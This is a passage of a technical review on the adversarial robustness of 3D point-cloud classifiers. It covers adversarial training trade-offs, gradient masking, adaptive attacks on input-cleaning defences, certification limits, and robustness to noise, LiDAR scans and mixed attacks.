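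Sun and colleagues' ensembles suggest that the loss of clean accuracy can be reduced. Their best DGCNN ensemble scored 91.4% on clean ModelNet40 clouds, only 0.1 points below a single network with standard training, and 69.4% under attack. But an ensemble of three standard networks might score higher on clean clouds than a single one, so this comparison may understate the loss.

### When clean accuracy rises

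Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data is scarce. The shifted examples then add variety and keep the network from memorising the training set. This could well happen with point clouds, since ModelNet40 is a small dataset.

In Alonso and colleagues' 2026 tests, adversarial training raised clean accuracy in seven of ten combinations of network and dataset. PointMLP, a network built from simple per-point layers, gained the most, going from 78.9% to 83.7% on ScanObjectNN and from 89.7% to 91.5% on ModelNet40. The researchers chose each learning rate to suit standard training, so the tuning didn't favour the adversarially trained networks.

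However, some of their standard networks seem to have had room to improve. Their CurveNet scored 90.3% on ModelNet40, compared with 93.8% in Huang and colleagues' tests. The networks that gained accuracy also had little resistance to strong attacks. On ScanObjectNN, the adversarially trained PointMLP classified only 4.4% of clouds correctly under l∞ PGD-20, so this kind of training seems to work more like ordinary data augmentation than a defence.

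On ScanObjectNN, jigsaw pre-training raises DGCNN's clean accuracy after training against point-shifting attacks from 74.4% to 79.0%, just below the 79.3% of standard training. Sun and colleagues got higher clean accuracy when they trained against attacks that drop or add points instead.

| DGCNN on ScanObjectNN, attack in training | Clean accuracy without pre-training | Clean accuracy with jigsaw pre-training |
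|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 79.3% | Not reported |
| Shifting points | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| Dropping 100 points | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| Adding 100 points | 77.4% | 83.1% |

Training on attacked clouds lowered accuracy in all three cases, and pre-training raised it again by about five points. Pre-training might raise the accuracy of a standard DGCNN by just as much, but that figure is missing. If so, adversarial training would still lower accuracy by several points, and the 83.1% would reflect the benefit of the jigsaw pre-training.

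Huang and colleagues report that two networks had higher clean accuracy with PointCAT than with standard training on ShapeNetPart, a set of shapes in 16 categories. PointNet++ improved from 99.03% to 99.20%, or about five of 2,874 test shapes. CurveNet's published row is identical to DGCNN's in all eleven figures, almost certainly because of a copying error, so its reported gain shouldn't count as evidence.

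### Does a larger training budget cost more?

A larger training budget should lower clean accuracy more, because it makes more features unreliable. On images, Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy generally fell as the training budget grew. Nobody seems to have measured this for point clouds, where researchers have varied only the test budget.

The closest evidence comes from *PointACL*, in which Huang, An and colleagues varied a different setting, the weight of the penalty on differences between clean and shifted features. Increasing it raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. They suggest that the penalty makes the features of clean clouds too similar to those of attacked ones, which misleads the classifier when there is no attack. To measure the effect of the budget, one could train DGCNN with the 2021 recipe at budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, using several random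 seeds because the differences may be smaller than a percentage point.

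## Can the reported robust accuracies be trusted?

A reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on a network's accuracy under attack, because it counts the clouds on which one particular attack failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. Networks trained with the 2021 recipe have held up reasonably well against other attacks, but several defences that clean the input have not. Most of the recent alternatives to adversarial training have not yet been tested against attacks designed for them.

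### Gradient masking

PGD finds a harmful shift only if the gradient leads to one. A defence can make the gradient useless even though harmful shifts still exist, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classification. A tiny change in a coordinate almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its random start. The defence would look strong even though an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can still alter every number the classifier receives, because every coordinate lies within 0.05 of a value where the rounding changes. The attacker chooses the direction of each change by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

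This has happened before with images. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that most of the image defences they examined relied on masked gradients.

### Two defences that failed

DUP-Net cleans a cloud before a PointNet classifies it. It deletes points that are unusually far from their two nearest neighbours, then uses a second network, PU-Net, to add points until the cloud has 2,048. Sun, Koenig and colleagues ran a series of attacks on DUP-Net, each using knowledge of more of its parts than the last. The table gives the accuracy that remained under each attack.

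| Attack | PointNet alone | With PU-Net | Full DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| C&W, using PointNet's gradients | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| C&W, also using PU-Net's gradients | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% |
| C&W, also accounting for the deletion | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD, budget 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

DUP-Net's deletion step has no usable gradient, so at each iteration the adaptive attack works out which points DUP-Net would delete and computes the gradient through the remaining points. This attack moved the clouds about twice as far as the attack on PointNet alone, with an average l2 shift of 1.62 compared with 0.77.

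Plain PGD broke DUP-Net without being adapted to the defence, so the reported 84.5% reflected the choice of attack as much as the defence. C&W searches for the smallest shift that causes a misclassification, and a little cleaning of the point cloud can undo a shift that small.

GvG-PointNet++, which filters out patches that predict the wrong object centre, had a similar weakness. Its designers tested it with an attack on the classification loss alone, and the filter partly blocks that gradient. Sun, Koenig and colleagues changed the attack to also keep the centre predictions accurate, which let the damaged patches through the filter. With an l2 limit of δ = 0.08, accuracy fell from 25.2% under the original attack to 7.5% under the modified one.

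These failures are the main argument for adversarial training. An adversarially trained network has no added filter, so the test attack can use the network's exact gradients. But training can still produce masked gradients. The image classifiers that collapsed during single-step training resisted FGSM but misclassified every PGD example.

### Checks on adversarially trained networks

**Other losses and step sizes.** When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can become too small to use. An attacker can instead lower the margin

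$$Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x')$$

where $Z_y$ is the score of the correct class. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. A-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, shortens its steps when progress stalls and returns to the best cloud found so far.

Sun and colleagues ran both checks in 2021, with 200 steps and five random seeds. DGCNN remained the most robust of the three networks, even under A-PGD. On ModelNet40, the best pre-trained networks led those without pre-training by 2.6 to 15.3 percentage points across the additional attacks. Their lead under standard PGD was 2.2 to 14.2 points, so the benefit of pre-training doesn't seem to depend on the attack.

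If an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients beats one that does, the gradients are misleading. SPSA and NES estimate the gradient from the network's outputs on randomly shifted clouds. An evolution attack keeps the best 4 of 32 candidate shifts in each round. Sun, Koenig and colleagues tried all three on adversarially trained PointNets with a budget of 0.05 and a stated limit of 2,000 queries per cloud.

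| Pooling | FGSM | BIM, 200 steps | SPSA | NES | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 72.8% | 24.3% | 69.2% | 67.1% | 53.4% |
| Median | 77.6% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 65.2% | 57.8% |
| Sum | 44.4% | 33.5% | 65.3% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| DeepSym | 61.4% | 52.5% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

BIM beat the gradient-free attacks in every row, as expected when gradients are informative. But with max and median pooling, all three gradient-free attacks beat FGSM. The gradient at the clean cloud is evidently a poor guide for those networks, so an attack needs repeated steps.

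The check with SPSA and NES can only detect severe gradient masking. Both attacks used 32 samples for each gradient estimate, while a cloud has 3,072 coordinates. On average, 32 random directions capture only about 1% of the squared length of the true gradient, and 2,000 queries allow only about 60 estimates.

A direct attack on a network is failing if clouds made to fool a different network work better against it. Sun and colleagues' transfer tests found the opposite. Their supplement reports that, on ScanObjectNN, networks pre-trained on different tasks were about 15 percentage points more accurate on each other's adversarial clouds than on their own.

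With a large enough perturbation budget, an attacker can turn any object into any other, so accuracy should eventually fall to near zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. The 2021 study tested budgets only up to 0.06, where DGCNN still has 48.9% accuracy, so this check is incomplete.

PointNet's robust accuracy varies more between training runs than DGCNN's. Over five runs, its standard deviation was about two or four times as large, depending on how the supplement's ambiguous figures are read. A three-point difference between single runs is therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference for PointNet than for DGCNN. Pre-training reduced PointNet's reported spread from 3.76 to 0.40.

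### Why does PointNet score 16.1% in one study and 37.9% in another?

Both studies trained a max-pooled PointNet without T-Nets on ModelNet40, using PGD-7 with a budget of 0.05. The 21.8-point gap between their results is far too large to be due to chance.

The test attack doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies ran PGD-200 with steps of 0.005. The 2020 network also did worse on clean clouds, so the cause must be mainly the training or the preparation of the clouds.

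Tuning explains only a small part of the gap. Even with T-Nets and the original learning-rate schedule, PointNet reached 33.6% in the 2021 study, which leaves more than 17 points unexplained.

The random rotation of the training clouds in 2020 is probably the largest factor, since a harder training task would also explain the lower clean accuracy. The smaller training steps and a possible difference in scale could also contribute. Raising the test budget from 0.05 to 0.06 lowered the 2021 PointNet's accuracy by 12.8 points, so even a modest difference in scale could matter, though it would matter less if the network also trained on the relatively larger shifts.

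Another possible factor is dropout, which switches off random features during training to reduce overfitting. Sun, Koenig and colleagues removed it in 2020. The 2021 study describes its PointNet as the original design without T-Nets, so that model probably kept dropout.

How much each of these contributed is unknown.

### Why does adversarial training look so weak in the PointCAT study?

PGD appears to succeed about twice as often against Huang et al.'s adversarially trained DGCNN as it does against Sun et al.'s. The table lists the differences between the two studies.

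| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in training | l∞, 0.05, seven steps | l2, δ = 0.04, four steps |
| Attack in testing | l∞, 0.05, 200 steps | l2, δ = 0.02, ten steps |
| Size of the cloud | Cube with edges of 2 | "Unit cube" |
| Length and schedule | 250 epochs, stepwise | 155 epochs, cosine |
| Attack success or error, standard training | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| Attack success or error, adversarial training | 38.0% | 74.1% |

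Sun and colleagues' percentages include clouds that the network got wrong without an attack. The attack succeeded on 31.6% of the clouds that their adversarially trained DGCNN had classified correctly. If Huang and colleagues counted only such clouds, the gap is even wider.

The two attacks did almost equally well against an undefended DGCNN, so the studies differ mainly in how much adversarial training helped. It lowered the failure rate by 59 percentage points in one study and by 21 in the other.

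The norm could account for some of this. With δ = 0.02, the attacker can move 163 points by 0.087, the farthest that Sun and colleagues' budget allows any point to move, if the other 861 stay in place. If "unit cube" means a cube with edges of length 1, the attacker can move 655 points by the equivalent distance. A budget means little unless its norm is given. For example, one of Alonso and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 88.5% accuracy under PGD-20 with an l2 limit, but only 19.5% with an l∞ limit.

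But Huang and colleagues also trained with the l2 norm, at twice the test budget, so their network should have coped fairly well with the smaller shifts used in testing. In the l∞ norm, Sun and colleagues' DGCNN was 80.9% accurate at a test budget of 0.02, half the budget it trained on.

Training at δ = 0.04 gave little protection at δ = 0.02, and this remains unexplained. Four attack steps may have been too few to produce strong training examples. The learning-rate schedule probably matters less, because Sun and colleagues' DGCNN reached 58.7% with its original cosine schedule.

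The study's AutoAttack results don't establish whether the reported robust accuracies can be trusted. On an adversarially trained PointNet, AutoAttack succeeded on 65.2% of clouds and plain PGD on 82.6%. AutoAttack includes A-PGD, so it should do about as well as plain PGD or better under the same perturbation limit. Huang and colleagues used AutoAttack's default settings, so the limits probably differed.

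### Why transfer scores need their own table

A transfer attack can fail simply because it targets another network's weaknesses. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) tests Xiang and colleagues' 2018 attack, which it calls 3D-Adv, on four networks with standard training. On ModelNet40, the attack's success rate was 100.0% against PointNet but 1.4% against DGCNN, 4.9% against PCT and 1.3% against PointMamba, a newer design that processes the points as a sequence.

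By that measure, an undefended DGCNN resists 98.6% of attacks. PGD with DGCNN's own gradients leaves it with 3.2% accuracy.

Ji and colleagues' benchmark uses attacks generated on a different network, so its scores can't be compared directly with white-box results, even at the same budget. These transfer scores depend partly on how similar the two networks are. They give only an upper limit on white-box robust accuracy at the same budget, and the white-box accuracy can be much lower.

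### Are recent defences tested any better?

*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network's final layer with one whose class vectors are all separated by the same angle. The network learns to align each cloud's features with the vector for its class. DGCNN's average accuracy over five attacks rose from 27.2% to 80.9% without adversarial examples in training.

There are reasons to doubt that the gain would survive an adaptive attack. Replacing the final layer and retraining raised PointNet's accuracy under a repeated gradient attack from 1.6% to 78.5%. Such a large gain from such a small change could well be due to gradient masking. The full defence also deletes outliers before classification, as DUP-Net does. None of the paper's nine attacks targets this defence, yet two designed to preserve the object's surface cut DGCNN's accuracy to 31.9% and 28.4%.

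The comparison with adversarial training is also weak. For the baseline, Huang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network on a mixture of clean and attacked clouds. The PointNet version averaged 25.3% accuracy under attack, worse than the 39.5% of an undefended PointNet. A network trained with the 2021 recipe would be a much fairer comparison.

Other recent papers also rely on general-purpose attacks in their main tests. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* uses eight of them. The full model did well under the attack labelled PGD, but its accuracy was only 40.0% under AdvPC, which uses an autoencoder to make its shifts transfer better to other models. Alonso and colleagues list only standard attacks for MAPR. An adaptive test would have to pass the gradient through the calculation of MAPR's 17 geometric values per point.

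Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) did use adaptive attacks in *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time*. They tested PointDP, a 2023 defence that cleans each cloud with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise. With PointNet++ as the classifier and an l∞ budget of 0.05, accuracy was 78% on clean clouds and 66.9% under PGD, but fell to 38.9% when AdvPC targeted the features that guide the cleaning. PointDP lost much of its apparent robustness but didn't collapse as DUP-Net did, so input cleaning may still have some value.

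One result from Lin and colleagues shows why each attack needs checking. They attacked half of the test set and left the other half clean. CurveNet scored 87.5% under an l2 attack on PointDP's internal features, compared with 80.4% on clean clouds. An attack shouldn't improve accuracy, so either the attacked half was easier or the attack wasn't working.

Their own method keeps training the classifier on the point clouds it receives during use. This raised robust accuracy from 38.9% to 64.2%, but the attacker had only the original weights. Accuracy also improved under black-box attacks, which is some evidence that the gain doesn't come only from hiding the updated network, though these attacks aren't a full adaptive test.

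### Can anyone prove a lower limit?

A certificate proves that no shift within a stated limit can change the label. Randomised smoothing, as *PointCert* (2023) describes it, adds random noise to many copies of a cloud and takes a majority vote among the classifier's answers. The vote can't change as long as the l2 size of the attack stays below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

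To cover every shift in an l∞ ball of 0.05, a randomized smoothing certificate for 1,024 points needs an l2 radius of at least 2.77. If all of 10,000 noisy copies of an object get the same label, the probability of that label under the noise is at least 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then about $3.2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so $\sigma$ has to be 0.87. On axes from −1 to 1, that much noise would destroy almost any object. With a more tolerable $\sigma$ of 0.1, the certificate covers an l∞ budget of only about 0.006.

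*PointGuard* (2021) certifies that its prediction will stay the same if an attacker changes no more than a certain number of points. The attacker may move those points any distance, or add and delete points. PointGuard classifies many small random subsets of the cloud and takes a vote, so changing only a few points leaves most subsets untouched. With 16 points per subset, about half of the subsets stay untouched when the attacker changes 43 of 1,024 points. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.05 moves nearly all the points, so this kind of certificate doesn't cover it. PointCert also certifies against a limited number of changed points, but its guarantee is deterministic, while PointGuard's holds only with high probability.

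3DCertify, which Lorenz and colleagues introduced in 2021, calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a range of transformations, such as all rotations up to a certain angle. In principle, the same approach can cover an l∞ ball, but the bounds tend to loosen with every layer. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the certificates then available for point clouds didn't apply to l∞ shifts. There still seems to be no published certificate for a network like DGCNN at a budget of 0.05, so there is no proven lower bound above zero on its robust accuracy, which is reported as 62.0%.

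## Does training on small shifts protect against other attacks and sensor noise?

Training on small point shifts protects well against random noise and partially against other attacks that move points by a limited amount. It helps much less against an attacker who can place new points freely. One adversarially trained network did worse than an ordinary one on simulated LiDAR scans. Training on several kinds of attack widens the protection, but mostly to those kinds.

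### Other attacks that shift points

Huang and colleagues ran four more attacks on a PointNet trained with four-step PGD. AutoAttack and AdvPC keep the shift within a fixed limit. AdvPC also tries to make the shifted cloud fool the classifier after an autoencoder has rebuilt it. The other two attacks, 3D-Adv (Xiang and colleagues, 2018) and GeoA3 (from *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*), have no fixed limit. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

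| Attack | Fixed limit | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES | PointCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Yes | 95.3% | 65.2% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| AdvPC | Yes | 99.8% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 57.5% |
| 3D-Adv | No | 99.9% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 37.1% |
| GeoA3 | No | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 74.3% |

3D-Adv penalises distance from the original cloud, and GeoA3 also penalises changes in curvature. When an attack fails, the search lowers the penalty's weight and tries again. When the weight is close to zero, the attacker can move the points as far as necessary. In the extreme case, the points of a chair end up on the surface of a table, and a network that still classified the cloud as a chair would be wrong.

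A success rate near 100% therefore doesn't show that adversarial training failed. For attacks without a limit, the useful measure is how far the points had to move, which Huang and colleagues don't report. When Sun and colleagues limited a C&W attack to an l∞ ball of radius 0.05, it produced its target label on only 11.2% of clouds against an adversarially trained PointNet. GeoA3's 74.3% success rate against PointCAT is harder to interpret. An attack without a limit should nearly always succeed eventually, so its search probably got stuck or ran out of steps on about a quarter of the clouds.

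Alonso and colleagues tested SI-PGD, a geometry-aware version of PGD that works within a perturbation budget and penalises changes in the distances between neighbouring points. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack on all five of their networks on ModelNet40, by between 5.4 and 27.1 percentage points. DGCNN gained the most, rising from 44.0% to 71.1%. Under plain l∞ PGD, the same adversarially trained DGCNN scored only 42.6%. SI-PGD's penalty makes the altered point clouds look more natural, but it weakens the attack by steering it away from some of the most damaging shifts.

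The scores in *APC* look much better. Its adversarially trained PointNet kept 81.5% accuracy under GeoA3, an attack that succeeded on nearly every cloud in Huang and colleagues' study, and 76.2% under AdvPC. *APC* describes its attacks as white-box, but the same network scored 85.8% under PGD and 85.9% on clean clouds, and a true white-box PGD attack should lower accuracy by much more than 0.1 points. The researchers probably made the attacked clouds once, against the undefended PointNet, and reused them to test every defence.

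If so, the results measure transfer, and adversarial training helps a good deal even against recent attacks. Under the attack by Lou and colleagues, which hides its changes in complex regions of the surface, PointNet's accuracy was 0.9% undefended and 51.6% with adversarial training. DGCNN's accuracy rose from 19.7% to 72.8%. There seem to be no published results for *Topo-ADV*, the 2026 attack on a cloud's topological features, against a network trained with the 2021 recipe.

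### Training directly on dropped or added points

Deleting a point is an all-or-nothing change, so it has no gradient. The dropping attack that Sun and colleagues use estimates its effect from a smaller change. If a point moves towards the middle of the cloud, it no longer marks the object's surface, which is nearly the same as deleting it. Each point gets the score

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^2$$

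where $r_i$ is its distance from the median position of all the points. The score is high if moving the point inwards would raise the loss. The attack removes the highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores and repeats until 100 points are gone. It removes up to 14 at a time in training and five at a time in testing, which makes the test attack more precise.

The adding attack copies 100 randomly chosen points, then uses PGD to move the copies by up to 0.05 along each axis. The table compares accuracy under each attack after standard training and after training on that same attack.

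| Attack and network | ModelNet40, standard | ModelNet40, trained on the attack | ScanObjectNN, standard | ScanObjectNN, trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping, PointNet | 66.6% | 88.6% | 48.5% | 64.2% |
| Dropping, DGCNN | 75.5% | 93.6% | 60.9% | 77.1% |
| Dropping, PCT | 72.2% | 91.2% | 56.1% | 73.7% |
| Adding, PointNet | 78.6% | 83.3% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Adding, DGCNN | 65.5% | 85.3% | 38.0% | 63.5% |
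| Adding, PCT | 52.6% | 82.4% | 39.6% | 56.8% |

PointNet gains least from training on added points, but it also starts with the highest accuracy under the point-adding attack. A new point changes PointNet's output only if it supplies the maximum for one of the pooled features. In DGCNN and PCT, a new point also changes the features of other points.

Accuracy against point dropping on ModelNet40 is oddly high. DGCNN was 93.6% accurate under attack but 89.1% accurate on clean clouds. Sun and colleagues explain that the network trained only on clouds with missing points, so it fits those better. That can't fully explain the result, because 93.6% is also higher than the 91.5% that an ordinary DGCNN scores on clean clouds. The attack uses the correct label to choose which points to remove, so the pattern of holes may reveal the label. A network could learn to use that pattern, but this wouldn't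 help it when points are missing for other reasons.

### Shift-trained networks against added and dropped points

Alonso and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether training on shifts protects against the other two threats. They trained five networks on a mixture of clean and shifted clouds, then let an attacker add 100 points to the 2,048 in each cloud. They describe no limit on where the new points may go.

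| Accuracy with 100 added points | ModelNet40, standard | ModelNet40, trained on shifts | ScanObjectNN, standard | ScanObjectNN, trained on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 11.6% | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| PointNet++ | 16.5% | 22.6% | 13.2% | 24.6% |
| DGCNN | 25.7% | 45.3% | 32.1% | 27.4% |
| CurveNet | 0.4% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| PointMLP | 6.3% | 10.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% |

Only DGCNN on ModelNet40 gained much from shift training, and three of the five networks did worse on real scans. Shift training moves points that started on the object, so the training data never includes points far from it. Deleting outliers before classification helped more, raising the shift-trained DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 45.3% to 83.3%. However, an attacker who knew about the deletion could keep the new points closer to the surface.

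The dropping attack in the same study removes 100 points, about 5% of the cloud. Every network with standard training still scored at least 87.9% on ModelNet40 under this attack, so shift training had little room to help and raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The *APC* results suggest a larger benefit against a stronger attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under dropping from 36.1% to 59.1% for PointNet and from 58.1% to 67.4% for DGCNN, though the attacked clouds were probably made to fool the undefended networks.

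Alonso and colleagues used a weak attack for training. It is unknown how well a DGCNN trained with the 2021 recipe would classify point clouds with added or dropped points.

### Random noise and random gaps

Adversarial training gives much clearer gains when the changes are random. Huang and colleagues tested several versions of CurveNet on point clouds with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate or with points deleted at random.

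| Version of CurveNet | Clean | 4% noise | 8% noise | 70% of points deleted | 80% of points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.8% | 68.9% | 10.7% | 73.6% | 49.6% |
| Standard, outliers deleted | 91.0% | 76.5% | 27.8% | 61.4% | 38.9% |
| Standard, with PU-Net | 88.3% | 67.5% | 16.5% | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.3% | 81.2% | 47.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% |
| TRADES | 90.8% | 77.8% | 38.7% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
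| PointCAT | 90.8% | 88.0% | 64.0% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The gain from 10.7% to 47.5% under the stronger noise makes sense because noise, like the training attack, moves existing points without changing their number. If both figures use the same units, noise of 4% has the same average size per coordinate as the largest shift in training, and noise of 8% is twice as large. Random noise does far less damage than an attack of equal size, so a network that resists the worst shifts used in training should handle most random ones.

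Sun and colleagues also found that networks trained with their 2021 recipe stayed close to their clean accuracy under Gaussian and uniform noise.

A separate denoising network came close to PointCAT's accuracy under 8% noise, reaching 63.9%, but it lowered CurveNet's clean accuracy to 75.9%. Because it ran before every classification, each one took nearly four times as long, whereas adversarial training adds no time after training.

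The gain with deleted points is larger and more surprising. Deleting 80% of 1,024 points leaves 205 and makes the average gap between neighbours 2.2 times as wide. An ordinary CurveNet evidently depends on the usual spacing, because filling the gaps with PU-Net raises its accuracy by 19 percentage points. It is less obvious why training on shifts should remove that dependence. The three adversarially trained versions score within one percentage point of one another with 80% of the points deleted, but their scores span 25 percentage points under 8% noise. Something else they share, such as the way the researchers altered the training clouds, may explain part of the gain.

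### Corruption, LiDAR scans and rotation

ModelNet40-C contains the ModelNet40 test shapes with 15 common kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, changes in density such as occlusion, and transformations such as shearing. Huang and colleagues found almost no benefit from adversarial training on this dataset. PointNet's error rate was 26.3% with standard training, 25.3% with adversarial training and 25.2% with PointCAT. LBGAT raised it to 32.0%.

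Most of these corruptions don't resemble a small shift. Occlusion removes a whole side of the object, and background noise adds points that aren't part of it. Gains on a few kinds of noise therefore add little to an average over all 15 corruptions. The choice of network also matters, since the noise test used CurveNet, while PointNet is fairly robust to random noise even after standard training.

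The overall error rates on corrupted clouds somewhat understate how much adversarial training reduced PointNet's sensitivity to corruption, because it raised the error on clean clouds from 10.7% to 12.6%. Corruption added 15.6 percentage points of error after standard training and 12.7 after adversarial training.

Adversarial training had its worst result on simulated LiDAR scans. Huang and colleagues chose 100 objects from 20 easily confused ModelNet40 classes and scanned them from different positions with a virtual rotating LiDAR. They made 500 scans with the standard simulated sensor and 500 with a noisy one, each scan containing 1,000 to 8,000 points.

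| Version of CurveNet | Standard sensor | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.6% | 32.8% |
| Standard, outliers deleted | 45.4% | 35.2% |
| Adversarial training | 42.0% | 34.2% |
| TRADES | 37.2% | 31.4% |
| PointCAT | 65.0% | 52.2% |

With the standard sensor, adversarial training reduced the number of correctly classified scans by 33 out of 500. With the noisy sensor, it increased the number by seven, which could easily be chance. The scans come from only 100 objects, so even the larger difference is less certain than it would be with 500 separate objects. Still, there is no sign that resistance to small shifts carries over to LiDAR. A scanner captures only the near side of an object and records it in lines, and neither effect resembles a slight shift of every point. PointCAT did much better, perhaps because its contrastive loss pulls clouds of the same class together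 whatever their defects.

A small shift budget also leaves out rotation. A turn of 15 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.26, three times as far as an l∞ budget of 0.05 allows. *ART-Point* therefore trains on the most damaging rotations instead of shifts. Nobody seems to have published a test that combines its rotations with PGD shifts.

In *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that ordinary networks rely too heavily on a few points. They measure each point's influence by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the correct class's score rises when the point is added to many subsets of the cloud. Removing the most influential points lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

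Their method, DesenAT, uses this to make training examples:

1. Train a network normally and compute the Shapley value of every point in the training clouds.
2. Remove a random share of the most influential points, and apply random spatial transformations to the rest.
3. Train the network on the damaged clouds, and also train it to match its own output on the clean versions.

The last step, self-distillation, is meant to make up for the information lost with the missing points. Tian and colleagues report better accuracy on two sets of corrupted clouds, ModelNet-C and PointCloud-C, with no loss on clean ones.

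They also found that influence was spread more evenly over the points in networks with "adversarial training". But the training examples in that comparison came from alterations similar to the test corruptions, not from PGD, so the finding doesn't show that training on point shifts has the same effect. DesenAT also doesn't search for the worst shift within a budget, so it complements PGD training but can't replace it.

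### Mixing attacks in training

If each kind of training protects mainly against its own kind of attack, the obvious remedy is to train on several kinds. Ji and colleagues do this in their hybrid training. They add 200 points to each cloud in one part of each class, remove 300 influential points from each cloud in another part, and apply the attack they call PGD, with a budget of 0.20, to a third part. They then add the attacked clouds to the training data.

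In the benchmark, the attacker can't see the defended network, so it trains a PointNet with different settings, makes clouds that fool that PointNet, and submits them to the defended network. Of the 11 attacks, one adds 100 points, one drops 200, and nine shift points by up to 0.16 along each axis. Hybrid training raised average accuracy across eight networks from 67.1% without a defence to 79.4%. Accuracy reached 83.5% when the clouds were first cleaned by deleting outliers and rebuilding the surface.

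These averages include accuracy on clean clouds, and some of the results reported for hybrid training look wrong. For the last four networks in the table, the accuracies under two of the attacks match those of another defence, IF-Defense, to two decimal places. Accuracy under PGD is about 80% for the first four networks but between 39% and 54% for the last four, although all eight were supposedly trained on PGD. Another table in the paper gives PointNet with hybrid training 76.3% under the SIA attack, but the main table gives 53.1%, and the higher figure belongs to the combined defence.

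The first four networks (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv) show no such problem. The next table gives their average results, excluding clean accuracy, and separates the three attacks used in hybrid training from the other eight. IF-Defense needs no attacked clouds for training because it uses a network that has learned what clean surfaces look like and moves the points to fit one.

| Defence | Three attacks in the training mix | Eight other attacks | All eleven |
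|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| IF-Defense | 65.1% | 81.1% | 76.8% |
| Hybrid training | 83.4% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Hybrid training with both cleaning steps | 81.2% | 84.0% | 83.2% |

Hybrid training gains 27 points on the attacks it trained on and 11 on the other eight, so some of the protection carries over. But it does worse than IF-Defense on those eight, and its small overall lead comes entirely from the attacks in its training mix. Combining the two works well, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about IF-Defense's cleaning step.

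Hybrid training isn't consistently better than ordinary adversarial training either. *APC* tested it with a different mix of attacks. On ModelNet40, hybrid training scored 4.0 points higher for PointNet and 4.8 higher for PointNet++, but 0.9 lower for DGCNN. On real scans, it scored about 2.6 points lower for PointNet and PointNet++ and was level for DGCNN. The network may learn less about each attack because the training data is split among several.

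### APC

APC leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a small network in front of it. For each point, this network combines a description of the nearest neighbours with a description of the whole cloud, then outputs three numbers that it adds to the point's coordinates. The aim is to cancel the attacker's shift. Training uses pairs of clean and attacked clouds and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{geo}} + \beta\, L_{\text{sem}}$$

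$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss on the repaired cloud. $L_{\text{geo}}$ is the Chamfer distance from the repaired cloud to the clean one, and $L_{\text{sem}}$ is the difference between the classifier's features for the two clouds.

The table gives the average accuracy over 11 attacks on ModelNet40.

| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 41.4% | 14.6% |
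| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| Hybrid training | 80.1% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| APC | 84.7% | 84.9% | 83.4% |

The variety of attacks used in training matters. With the total amount of data held constant, APC's average for PointNet rose from 75.5% after training on one kind of attack to 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three.

An APC trained for one classifier can also protect another, though not always as well as other cleaning methods. A PointNet behind an APC trained for a different network scored 77.2%, compared with 80.6% for IF-Defense, which contradicts the claim in *APC* that it beats the other methods for every pair of networks. APC is much faster, taking 0.002 seconds per cloud compared with 3.2 for IF-Defense.

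APC's lead over adversarial training means little until someone attacks the repair network and the classifier together. This would be easy to try because APC, unlike outlier deletion, has usable gradients. The published comparisons pair APC with ordinary classifiers. Placing it in front of an adversarially trained classifier might give more protection, and the adversarial training would still be in place if an adaptive attack broke APC.

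### Manifold-aligned regularisation

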